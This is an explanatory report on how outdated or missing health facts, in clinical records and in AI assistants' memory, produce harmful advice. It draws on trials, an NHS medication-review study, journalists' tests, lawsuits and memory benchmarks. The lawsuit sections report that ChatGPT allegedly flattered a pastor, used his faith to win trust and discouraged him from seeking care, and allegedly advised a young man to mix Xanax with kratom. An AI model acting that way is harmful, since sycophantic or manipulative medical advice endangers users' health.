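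In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) cite their own earlier measurements of gaps in problem lists. In one US network, the problem list included the condition for 78.5% of patients with breast cancer, 61.9% of those with diabetes and only 4.7% of those with kidney failure or insufficiency. For diabetes, the share ranged from 60.2% to 99.4% across ten institutions, so a rule that relies on the list may work well at one hospital but miss four in ten patients with diabetes at another. Clinicians the team had interviewed described a vicious circle in which they stopped updating the lists because the lists were already unreliable.

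The trial tested a remedy at four health systems. Software inferred 12 heart, lung and blood conditions from test results, prescriptions, procedures and billing codes, then suggested adding the missing diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see these suggestions or not. Clinicians who saw them added 22.1% of the missing diagnoses, and the others added 2.3%.

At one of the four systems, the team also checked whether fuller lists led to better care, and found no improvement on standard quality measures. For example, 62.0% of patients with high blood pressure in the intervention group had it under control, compared with 62.9% in the control group. Earlier observational research had found that patients with heart failure on their list were more likely to get the recommended drugs. The trial raises the possibility that careful doctors both record the diagnosis and prescribe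 the drugs, and that the list entry itself changes little.

Two features of the trial limit that conclusion. Most of the gaps remained even in the intervention group. The software also often inferred a diagnosis from the drugs used to treat it, so some of these patients were presumably already getting the right care from a doctor who knew what they had. Because those doctors didn't depend on the missing entry, it mattered less than it would to a program that reads only the list.

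Rules can also fail when the record is right. In 2016, Adam Wright and other researchers described a reminder at a Boston hospital to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. Someone changed the internal code for amiodarone in another part of the system, but the reminder still checked for the old one. Patients who had started the drug earlier still had the old code, so the number of reminders fell gradually instead of dropping straight to zero, and nobody noticed for years. The researchers also surveyed hospital informatics officers, and more than nine in ten had seen at least one malfunction in decision-support software.

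### How clinicians respond to software

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many overrides are reasonable, such as dismissing an interaction alert for a drug the patient stopped last year. But a clinician who has dismissed twenty such alerts is less likely to read the next one, so stale entries can do damage even when each false alarm is harmless.

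In Wright's trial, clinicians did not act on 77.9% of the suggestions, although early testing had shown that they were usually right. Wright and colleagues suspect that some clinicians were tired of alerts and that others didn't see the list as their job. In a separate study, they paid trainee doctors $1.45 per chart to confirm whether patients' spleens had been removed. This worked at least twice as well as an alert during the visit.

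The opposite response is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for it. In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of automation bias and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

LLM advice can have the same effect. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians often missed errors in an LLM's output and became less accurate at diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% for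 diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group whose advice was correct throughout. Both groups used AI, so the trial shows how flawed advice compares with correct advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Clinicians override alerts and trust wrong advice in different settings. An alert interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, while the advice in Qazi's trial answered a question the doctor was already working on. A health assistant's answer is much closer to the advice in the trial. The trial may also have been easier than real life in one respect, because its planted errors were in the advice itself, where a doctor could spot bad medicine. Advice based on a wrong record can be medically sound for the patient the record describes but wrong for the actual patient.

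Malpractice claims confirm that such errors sometimes reach patients. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) reports that one US insurer's claims involving EHRs rose from seven in 2010 to 22 a year by 2017–2018. Causes included copied text, incorrect entries and alerts that failed to appear. Hospitals and practices were adopting EHRs rapidly, so more claims may not mean a higher risk per patient. An analysis of Colorado physicians' claims found no significant difference between those who used an EHR and those who didn't. Reviewers judged only 3% of claims plausibly related to EHRs, but could not classify another 15%.

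### An LLM reviewing real NHS records

The closest study to a health assistant reading a synced chart is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, the real records of National Health Service (NHS) patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England, and asked it to find medication problems and propose a fix. A clinician with expertise in medication safety judged its output for 277 patients. The team had chosen these patients to include many complicated cases.

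The model was very good at detecting that something was wrong. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not. It was much worse at working out what was wrong and how to fix it. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients and proposed a fully correct fix for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 it correctly cleared, its answer was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

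Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in the other patients' reviews. They attribute 86% of these to a poor grasp of context. The other 14% were errors of medical fact.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident on uncertain information | 51 | Told a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months before |
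| Misunderstanding of how UK care works | 30 | Treated two strengths of ramipril, which together made up the intended dose, as a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Stated that a brand of angina medicine contained clopidogrel, an antiplatelet drug |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

"Context" here covers much more than stale or missing facts. The team did not count those separately, but its case descriptions include several. The woman in the first row may have given birth early or lost the pregnancy, so the right first step was to ask. Another patient, a 39-year-old with type 1 diabetes, had no insulin on her medication list, and the model recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin, so she was almost certainly getting it from a hospital clinic, whose prescriptions did not appear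 in her GP's record.

In two other cases, the model treated a listed prescription as proof that the patient was taking the drug, though the record contained the correction. A 95-year-old man's record listed two similar blood-pressure drugs as active. The model warned of a dangerous duplication, though a note on the prescription explained that one was replacing the other during a shortage. In the other case, the model told a woman's doctor to stop her simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, though her record already included an instruction to stop it while she took an antibiotic.

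These cases fall into two of the team's subgroups, which contain 42 and 11 failures and together make up 30% of the total. The subgroups also include unrelated errors, such as stopping a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist. Some failures in other subgroups also involve missing information, because the records lacked patients' goals for end-of-life care. The study therefore shows that stale and missing facts in real records cause bad recommendations, but it doesn't establish how often.

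The model acted on the old pregnancy even though it was instructed to consider whether an issue was current or already resolved. It also had to recommend specific actions such as "Stop diltiazem" rather than vaguer ones such as reviewing the heart medicines, and it could not ask questions. Normand and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the overconfidence. Much stronger models have appeared since and should be better at reading a note beside a prescription, but no model can read a hospital prescription that is missing from its input.

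The clinician judged that, if someone followed the recommendations without further review, 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% would cause moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because the model advised immediately stopping the verapamil that was controlling a patient's heart rate. These are one person's predictions, since no patient received the advice.

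The clinician also saw the model's answers before judging them. To estimate the effect, the team ran the model ten times on each patient. It cleared the patients it had originally cleared only 62.9% of the time. From this, the team calculated that the model should agree with a correct answer for at most 87.8% of patients, yet the clinician had agreed with it on 95.7%. The team took the gap as evidence that seeing the model's answer made the clinician more likely to agree with it. The study's main detection rates may therefore be inflated by a form of automation bias in its reviewer.

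### What carries over to a user at home

Everyone in these studies who received bad information had some training and, usually, a colleague who might catch the error later. A user who asks an assistant about her pills may have neither. This matters most when she can act on wrong advice alone. She needs a prescriber and a pharmacist to start a prescription drug, but she can stop one, skip a dose or take ibuprofen for a headache straight away. In the NHS study, the one potentially severe failure was advice to stop a drug.

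But the patient knows things that no clinician could learn from the chart. The woman on the pill knew whether she was still pregnant, and the woman with diabetes knew where her insulin came from. Either could have corrected the model in a sentence if asked. An assistant that talks to the patient has an advantage over software that only reads records, provided it uses the conversation to check them.

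That knowledge has limits. Allen thought that patients often aren't sure what they are taking, and patients on 15 or more medicines were more likely to receive one their doctor had stopped. Few people can say whether a childhood rash was an allergy. A user can also object to what an answer states, but not to the absence of a warning they didn't know to expect. Clinicians also have trouble noticing when a warning rule fails to run, as the amiodarone case showed, but they at least know that such rules exist.

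The trials of automation bias do not show how lay users compare with doctors. Users have less medical knowledge, which suggests they would be worse at spotting a bad recommendation. But when a recommendation is wrong only because the record is wrong, users are better placed to notice, because they know more about their own lives than a doctor does. The studies of overrides suggest that if an assistant asks users to confirm every stored fact before each answer, they will probably start tapping "yes" without reading.

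Stopped prescriptions are a particular problem for connected records. If a doctor stops lisinopril but the pharmacy refills it anyway, the clinic's list correctly shows the doctor's decision but not what the patient is still taking. An assistant that reads only that list will leave lisinopril out of an interaction check. One that also had the pharmacy's dispensing history could notice the mismatch and ask the patient which bottle she is using. The pharmacists in Wisconsin could not easily do this before CancelRx.

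Errors can also pass from the user's software back to the clinic. Rowland and colleagues describe clinicians who base treatment decisions on data from consumer health apps without knowing that the patient entered something incorrectly or that a device failed. In their view, a clinician is more likely to be liable for the resulting harm if there was reason to doubt the data, such as a reading far out of line with the others. A tidy medication summary that a patient copied from her assistant would give a busy doctor little reason to doubt it.

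## Reported incidents and journalists' tests of consumer health assistants

There is much less evidence about consumer health assistants than about clinics, and it comes mainly from lawsuits and from journalists who tried the products on themselves. None of the cases below is a confirmed injury from a stale, missing or wrong stored fact. However, such injuries may have happened, because this section covers only a handful of publicised cases and is not based on a full search of court files. The plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits blame ChatGPT's memory, but for how it used facts that seem to have been true.

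### A failing grade from ten years of watch data

In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler connected his Apple Health data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, to the early version of ChatGPT Health. His column about the results, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. When he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, ChatGPT gave him an F. When he objected, the reply included an apology for a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and a suggestion to connect his medical records. After he did so, the grade rose to a D.

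Fowler panicked, went for a run and sent the report to his doctor. The doctor told him his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". The harm was a bad fright and possibly an unnecessary blood test, which the doctor ordered to look further into Fowler's heart health.

Much of the fault lay in how ChatGPT used weak data. It had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol but relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can run low, by 13% on average. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped each time he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently. Even if each stored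 reading matches what the watch showed at the time, the ten-year trend is misleading unless the software accounts for the changes of device.

Across conversations, ChatGPT also repeatedly lost facts it had been able to use before, including Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis. Missing age and gender could matter a great deal, because a VO2 max that is mediocre for a man of 30 is excellent for a woman of 60.

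When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade swung between F and B. His records hadn't changed, so they alone can't explain the swings. Forgotten facts might explain some of them, but Fowler doesn't link particular grades to particular omissions. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Anthropic's Claude, which also had his Apple Health data, gave him grades between C and B-minus. OpenAI said that it could not reproduce the swings and that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently in each conversation.

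This is the clearest public account of a consumer assistant losing track of basic facts about its user, though it describes one person's experience with a test version. OpenAI said it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release.

### A recorded diagnosis that ChatGPT disputed

MedCity News reported a very different story about the same product that week, in *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health*. Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US agency that runs Medicare, told it at an industry event. Her 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and inflames the muscles, and takes 21 medicines a day. Hoping to give up all her medicines, Morgan had applied to a trial of CAR-T, a treatment made from a patient's own re-engineered immune cells. The trial turned her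 down because she also had a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease that might flare dangerously if she came off them.

Morgan uploaded the medical records her mother, Gleason, had collected over the years and asked ChatGPT Health to find another trial. It found the same one and told her she was probably eligible. It interpreted her records as showing a microscopic form of colitis, which progresses more slowly and does not exclude patients from the trial. It also pointed to an old biopsy report on her tonsils that advised checking for autoimmune disease. Gleason said nobody had noticed that line during the 15 months it took to diagnose her daughter.

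If ChatGPT was right about the colitis, it found an error in a medical record that had kept a patient out of a trial. If it was wrong, acting on its answer would have exposed her to the risk that the trial's doctors wanted to avoid. The article reports no harm, but it doesn't report whether a doctor confirmed the new diagnosis or whether the trial admitted her.

The two stories conflict less than they seem to because the tasks were different. Morgan needed specific statements from a very long file, and a doctor can check such statements against original documents like a biopsy report. Fowler wanted a single grade that combined thousands of measurements, and no entry in his records could confirm it.

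### Mistakes that stored facts did not cause

In July 2026, the technology writer Amanda Caswell told ChatGPT that she had irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. It replied that she was likely in the first trimester of pregnancy. Caswell was in perimenopause, the years leading up to menopause, and her husband had had a vasectomy. She dismissed the answer and came to no harm.

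*ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong*, published in Tom's Guide the week that Health opened to all US adults, warns readers about the new product. But the writer's conversation took place the week before, and she mentions no connected record or saved memory. She describes typing in symptoms and getting a bad guess. A saved record of the vasectomy from an earlier chat might have prevented the mistake.

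*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, by the family physician Kenny Lin, describes an experiment in which British researchers gave 1,298 adults written medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots diagnosed 95% of the conditions. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the figure was 34%, no better than for people who used their usual sources, typically a search engine. Participants often gave the chatbot too little information for a diagnosis. This is a good argument for letting an assistant remember a user's medical history, provided the history is correct.

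Lin also summarises the best-known test of ChatGPT Health, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026. They wrote 60 medical cases, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the urgency of ChatGPT's advice with the urgency three physicians had assigned. The advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, ChatGPT recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

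Tangermann's *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health was almost 12 times as likely to play down symptoms after a simulated friend or patient said that the problem wasn't serious. OpenAI objected that the study was wrong about how people use the product.

The test measured how well ChatGPT judged urgency. The researchers described each patient's situation in the question, so ChatGPT had nothing to recall from earlier conversations. The results therefore can't show how often memory fails, but they show that an assistant can give dangerous advice even when its record is accurate.

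### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, the day before Health's general launch. His allegations appear in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side. He used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without connected records, but he uploaded X-rays and lab results. Memory was on by default. ChatGPT's profile of him included his age, faith and habit of tracking everything, and described him as "navigating complex health challenges".

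In June 2025, Winters began having severe dizzy spells, including one during a sermon. Emergency medics who examined him that day judged him stable. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. He spent most of the next five weeks there, although people at his church urged him to go to hospital. Hours before his collapse, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems.

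On July 13, massive blood clots in both lungs nearly killed Winters. His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he had moved so little, and that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. One doctor wrote that he did not appear to have dysautonomia. Winters says the illness cost him his job, his ministry and his home. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

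Tech Justice Law lists stored memory among GPT-4o's design defects and argues that ChatGPT used memories to win the trust of Winters, a pastor. It does not argue that the memories were out of date or false. Medical answers came with scripture and sermon-like language that recalled his Bible-study chats from months earlier. In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says that ChatGPT manipulated his beliefs "because it knew I was a pastor". Researchers call this over-personalization, which occurs when a remembered fact shapes an answer to which it is irrelevant, as Winters's faith was to whether he needed a scan.

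His medical history was relevant, but it may have misled ChatGPT in another way. Doctors had diagnosed him with a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis in 2024, which could explain groin pain. Groin pain can also come from a clot in a leg vein, and someone who has barely moved for weeks is at high risk of one. The earlier diagnoses were true, but they supported a harmless explanation when his recent immobility called for urgent care. It is unclear whether ChatGPT took the history from memory or from the conversation.

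ChatGPT came up with the dysautonomia diagnosis, and later answers built on it. If an assistant saves its own guess as a fact about the user, the guess can reappear months later as if it were an established diagnosis. The profile entries that Tech Justice Law quotes don't mention dysautonomia, so there is no sign that this happened to Winters.

After the embolism, ChatGPT allegedly steered him away from the rehabilitation his doctors recommended and back towards recovering at home. It appears to have repeated advice based on facts that had since changed, but the complaint attributes the behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

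### What ChatGPT remembered about Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on May 31, 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based supplement that can act like an opioid. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), the fullest account of their allegations, reports their claim that in June 2024 ChatGPT's memory recorded that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* quotes the entry as "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem". ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* also reports the claim that ChatGPT stored his history of substance abuse.

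On the day he died, Nelson felt sick after a large dose of kratom. ChatGPT suggested Xanax for the nausea, although it had warned earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives is "how people stop breathing". In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, his family's lawyers say that he followed ChatGPT's advice.

This is the most serious of these cases in which memory allegedly played a part, and the stored entry appears to have been correct. It should have made ChatGPT more cautious. A pharmacist who saw "severe substance use disorder" in a customer's file would not suggest a sedative to take with kratom. The parents allege that ChatGPT used the entry to tailor its drug advice when it should have ended those conversations or referred their son to treatment. If they are right, a more accurate memory would not have saved him, because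 the failure was in how the model used the entry.

The complaint also alleges that GPT-4o worked from a shortened stretch of recent conversation, so it lost its earlier refusals and warnings but kept the saved details about his drug use. That could help explain how the advice became more permissive over the months. It less obviously explains the last day, when the warning and the Xanax suggestion came in the same conversation.

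OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company also said current safeguards are designed to identify distress and handle harmful requests safely.

Two later lawsuits also concern treatment advice. In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Dupré (2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman whom ChatGPT allegedly coached to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. Stopping such medicine suddenly can cause seizures. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers the other suit, which involves advice on treating a man's mental health problems. It is unclear whether facts stored in ChatGPT's memory contributed to either case.

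### Why such errors go uncounted

Suppose an assistant puts lisinopril on the pregnant woman's July schedule, she keeps taking it, and a scan in September shows too little fluid around the baby. Her doctor would soon find out that she was taking the drug and would probably conclude, correctly, that she had never stopped, but might never hear about the schedule. The assistant's error would be counted only if she connected the harm to the schedule, traced the schedule to a note from January, and told someone who records such errors.

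Answers are hard to trace because users may not see which facts went into them. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, writes that Health does not show which records shaped an answer. The source lists under some personalized answers may be incomplete. Austria, a former critical care nurse, wants every personalized answer to state which health systems and dates the assistant searched. That would expose some missing facts, such as a hospital the user never connected, but it would not identify an outdated line on a medication list. If the error came from a memory, a background update may have rewritten that memory before anyone looked.

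When a nurse gives the wrong drug in a hospital, the nurse or a colleague who notices can file an incident report. No clinician sees a person's exchange with a health assistant at home, though clinicians sometimes hear about it later. Winters's occupational therapists noted "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT" in his chart, but the note became public only because he sued.

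Regulators may not hear of such cases either. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but companies whose products only provide information have no such duty. The head of the Food and Drug Administration said in January 2026 that AI making medical claims would need the agency's review, but Fowler pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that their assistants only provide information.

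The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, draws largely on news coverage. Its entry on Nelson, *Incident 1370* (2026), dates from February, three months before the claims about memory were made in the lawsuit. The description doesn't mention memory, and software classified the case as "exposure to toxic content", so anyone searching the database for memory failures would probably miss it.

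Lawsuits tend to involve severe injuries and a long trail of saved chats. Lawyers are unlikely to take a case over an outdated dose that left someone dizzy for a week. Lawsuits also tend to rest on claims that a company designed its product badly, which may be why the plaintiffs in both complaints criticise memory as a way of keeping users engaged and say little about whether its contents were accurate. Journalists' tests are limited by their length, since most last days or weeks. Fowler's was long enough to show that ChatGPT forgot his age, but testing whether it would detect that he had stopped a medicine could have taken months.

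## Experiments on whether language models notice that a remembered fact has expired

Researchers can write conversations in which a user's circumstances change and give them to a model all at once, instead of waiting months for real changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, does this with 400 everyday scenarios. Most models missed most of the changes. When asked directly, the best one usually recognised that a fact had expired, but it often relied on the old fact in its other answers.

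### The scenarios and the questions

Each STALE scenario depends on two remarks by the same user. The first establishes a fact, and the second implies that it is no longer true. Chao and colleagues ruled out explicit cues such as "I no longer".

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, like the one between the woman's pregnancy and her lisinopril. In one, a user who bikes to work every day asks for help choosing gear, and months later he mentions breaking his leg playing basketball. He has said nothing more about cycling, but a plan for his commute should no longer include it.

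Language models wrote the remarks, and at least one member of the team reviewed every scenario and corrected or discarded the weak ones. Software then expanded each remark into a short chat and placed the two chats among 48 unrelated ones. The full history is about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a long novel.

The team asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether he still commutes by bike. The loaded question assumes the old fact still holds, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The advice request is for a commute plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The models received each question separately, so one could not give a hint about another.

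Another language model marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240. In most of the disagreements, it failed an answer that the humans accepted, so the published scores are probably a little low.

### Results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems, with same-attribute conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the team's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

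| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Advice request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the LightMem memory system | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
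| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 55.2% overall. On same-attribute conflicts, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the loaded ones. The history was the same for both, so in many scenarios the model could identify the expired fact when asked directly but still answered the loaded question as if the fact were current. Propagated conflicts were harder for every system in the table on nearly every kind of question.

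The loaded questions are a harsh test for an assistant that talks to its own user. They refer to "the user" in the third person, as if the person asking had missed the news. Real users write about themselves, so if one writes "since I cycle to work every day" three months after breaking his leg, the leg has most likely healed. The result matters more when the false premise comes from another source, such as a relative with outdated information or a synced medication list.

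The advice requests are closer to ordinary use. Gemini failed 29% of those involving same-attribute conflicts and 45% of those involving propagated ones. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because an answer also counted as a failure if it was too vague to show which fact it relied on.

Every STALE scenario contains an expired fact and a question that depends on it, but most of what people ask an assistant involves nothing that has recently changed, so these percentages do not measure how often models err in everyday conversations. The test also combines several skills, so a model can fail because it never found the two remarks in 150,000 tokens or because it found them but did not connect them.

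### New facts that were retrieved but not used

To find out where memory systems fail, Chao and colleagues traced the steps of LightMem, which extracts notes from conversations and retrieves them later. LightMem scored highest of the five published memory systems they tested, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's score without a memory system.

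When the second remark arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar stored entries to see whether any needed updating. The old fact was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries for an update. In almost every case, LightMem kept both the old and new facts in the store.

The 20 retrieved notes included the new fact for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions and 67.8% of the advice requests. Even in those cases, the model gave wrong answers to 56.1% of the direct questions, 99.0% of the loaded questions and 78.6% of the advice requests. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed most of these errors, because the model already had the new fact.

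In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the model said that the user had moved. When asked a loaded question about neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began its answer with advice about Seattle. The old Seattle note ranked first among the retrieved notes, and the best Austin note ranked tenth. A lower rank for the newer note did not always lead to failure. In another scenario, a user who used to see friends twice a week had started night shifts that left one free evening. The note about the night shifts ranked fourth, but the model still warned against signing up for sessions on Tuesdays and Thursdays.

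*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored notes of Hermes, a personal agent, and found that Hermes also kept outdated values after 27–47% of revisions. When Hermes and a second agent, OpenJarvis, stored a proposal that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. A guess like the dysautonomia that ChatGPT suggested to Scott Winters could become a stored fact in this way.

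The LightMem figures probably exaggerate the problem for current products, because GPT-4o-mini is a weak model. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested some of the same memory systems with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, writing the answers. A-MEM scored 88.4% on this test, compared with 5.1% on STALE, and Mem0 scored 41.5%, compared with 8.3%. The two tests measure different things, so the stronger model may account for only part of the gain. Both systems used the same model in Ding and Wu's test, so the wide gap between them must come from how they store and retrieve facts.

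### Replacing an unrelated fact with an obsolete one

In STALE, the long history makes it hard to tell whether an old fact misleads a model or the model loses track of what it has read. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) removed the long history, giving models only four numbered statements and telling them to treat a higher number as newer. The questions came from an existing benchmark of invented updates. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd.

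The team asked 74 such questions under two conditions. In one, the model was given the latest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements. The correct statement and the amount of text stayed the same.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly when the obsolete version of the fact was absent. When it was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% (33 of 74) for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% (65 of 74) for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete answer, even though the new version was also present and the instructions explained which to prefer.

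In a separate test, Poikarayil and colleagues varied how much text Qwen2.5 retrieved from a history of 455 statements. Its accuracy fell from 45% with 64 tokens of evidence to 32% with 512, although the latest statement was always present. The errors were concentrated in questions where an obsolete version of the statement was also present. Giving a model more of a patient's history could therefore make some answers worse.

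The 44.6% is a poor guide to how a health assistant would perform, because both models are small and the one that did worse is also older. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same benchmark, this time with the full histories. The model answered 90% of the questions that depended on one fact and 60% of those that required combining several. Of its 200 errors, 98 were on questions that a simple program could answer by always taking the latest statement. Such a program could also pick the latest of three lisinopril doses, but it could not recognize that a pregnancy affects whether a patient should take lisinopril.

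A second problem is that the obsolete answers were often true in the real world and the updates were false. A model that names Beaumarchais may be relying on what it learned in training rather than failing to notice that a statement is out of date. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A model has learned nothing in training about which tablets a particular woman takes, so it may be less likely to repeat an old fact from a personal record.

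*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes instead, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's move from one team to another. It compared two memory stores that put the same statement first for all 468 questions. One had deleted the superseded versions, and the other had kept them. When the notes had no dates, two models' accuracy was 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points lower with the store that kept the old versions. The models may have known some of the older facts better from training, but here the newer facts were also true.

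Sorting the notes by date put the current fact first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%, but it did not reliably solve the problem. The old fact was still next to the current one, and one of Murshed's two models did worse with sorted notes than with unsorted ones.

Conclusions that an assistant has drawn from an old fact can also cause errors after someone corrects the fact. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, 99.6% when the researchers removed it, and 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated note of the same form and length. For example, a health assistant might record that a user takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium levels, and save a second note that the user should avoid potassium-based salt substitutes. The second note would remain in memory if someone deleted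 only the lisinopril record.

### Results on newer models

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 1,200 STALE questions and got 39.5% right. It was given only a short selection of passages from each history, and the search that chose them found both the old and the new remark in only 58% of scenarios. In many of the others, Sonnet could not have detected that anything had changed, so its score does not show that it is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

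Sun and He then added a step that checked each draft answer against dated evidence from the user's history and rewrote it if necessary, which raised the score to 73.6%. They also tested a simpler check, in which GPT-5.5 looked for outdated assumptions in the draft itself. It caught all of them in answers to loaded questions and 88% in answers to direct ones, but only 38% in answers to advice requests, because advice can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning where she lives.

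A dangerous pill schedule can also depend on an outdated fact without stating it. A schedule that lists lisinopril without a warning is safe only if the user is not pregnant, but it doesn't mention pregnancy. A checker therefore has to start from the fact that the user is pregnant and work out how that affects the schedule.

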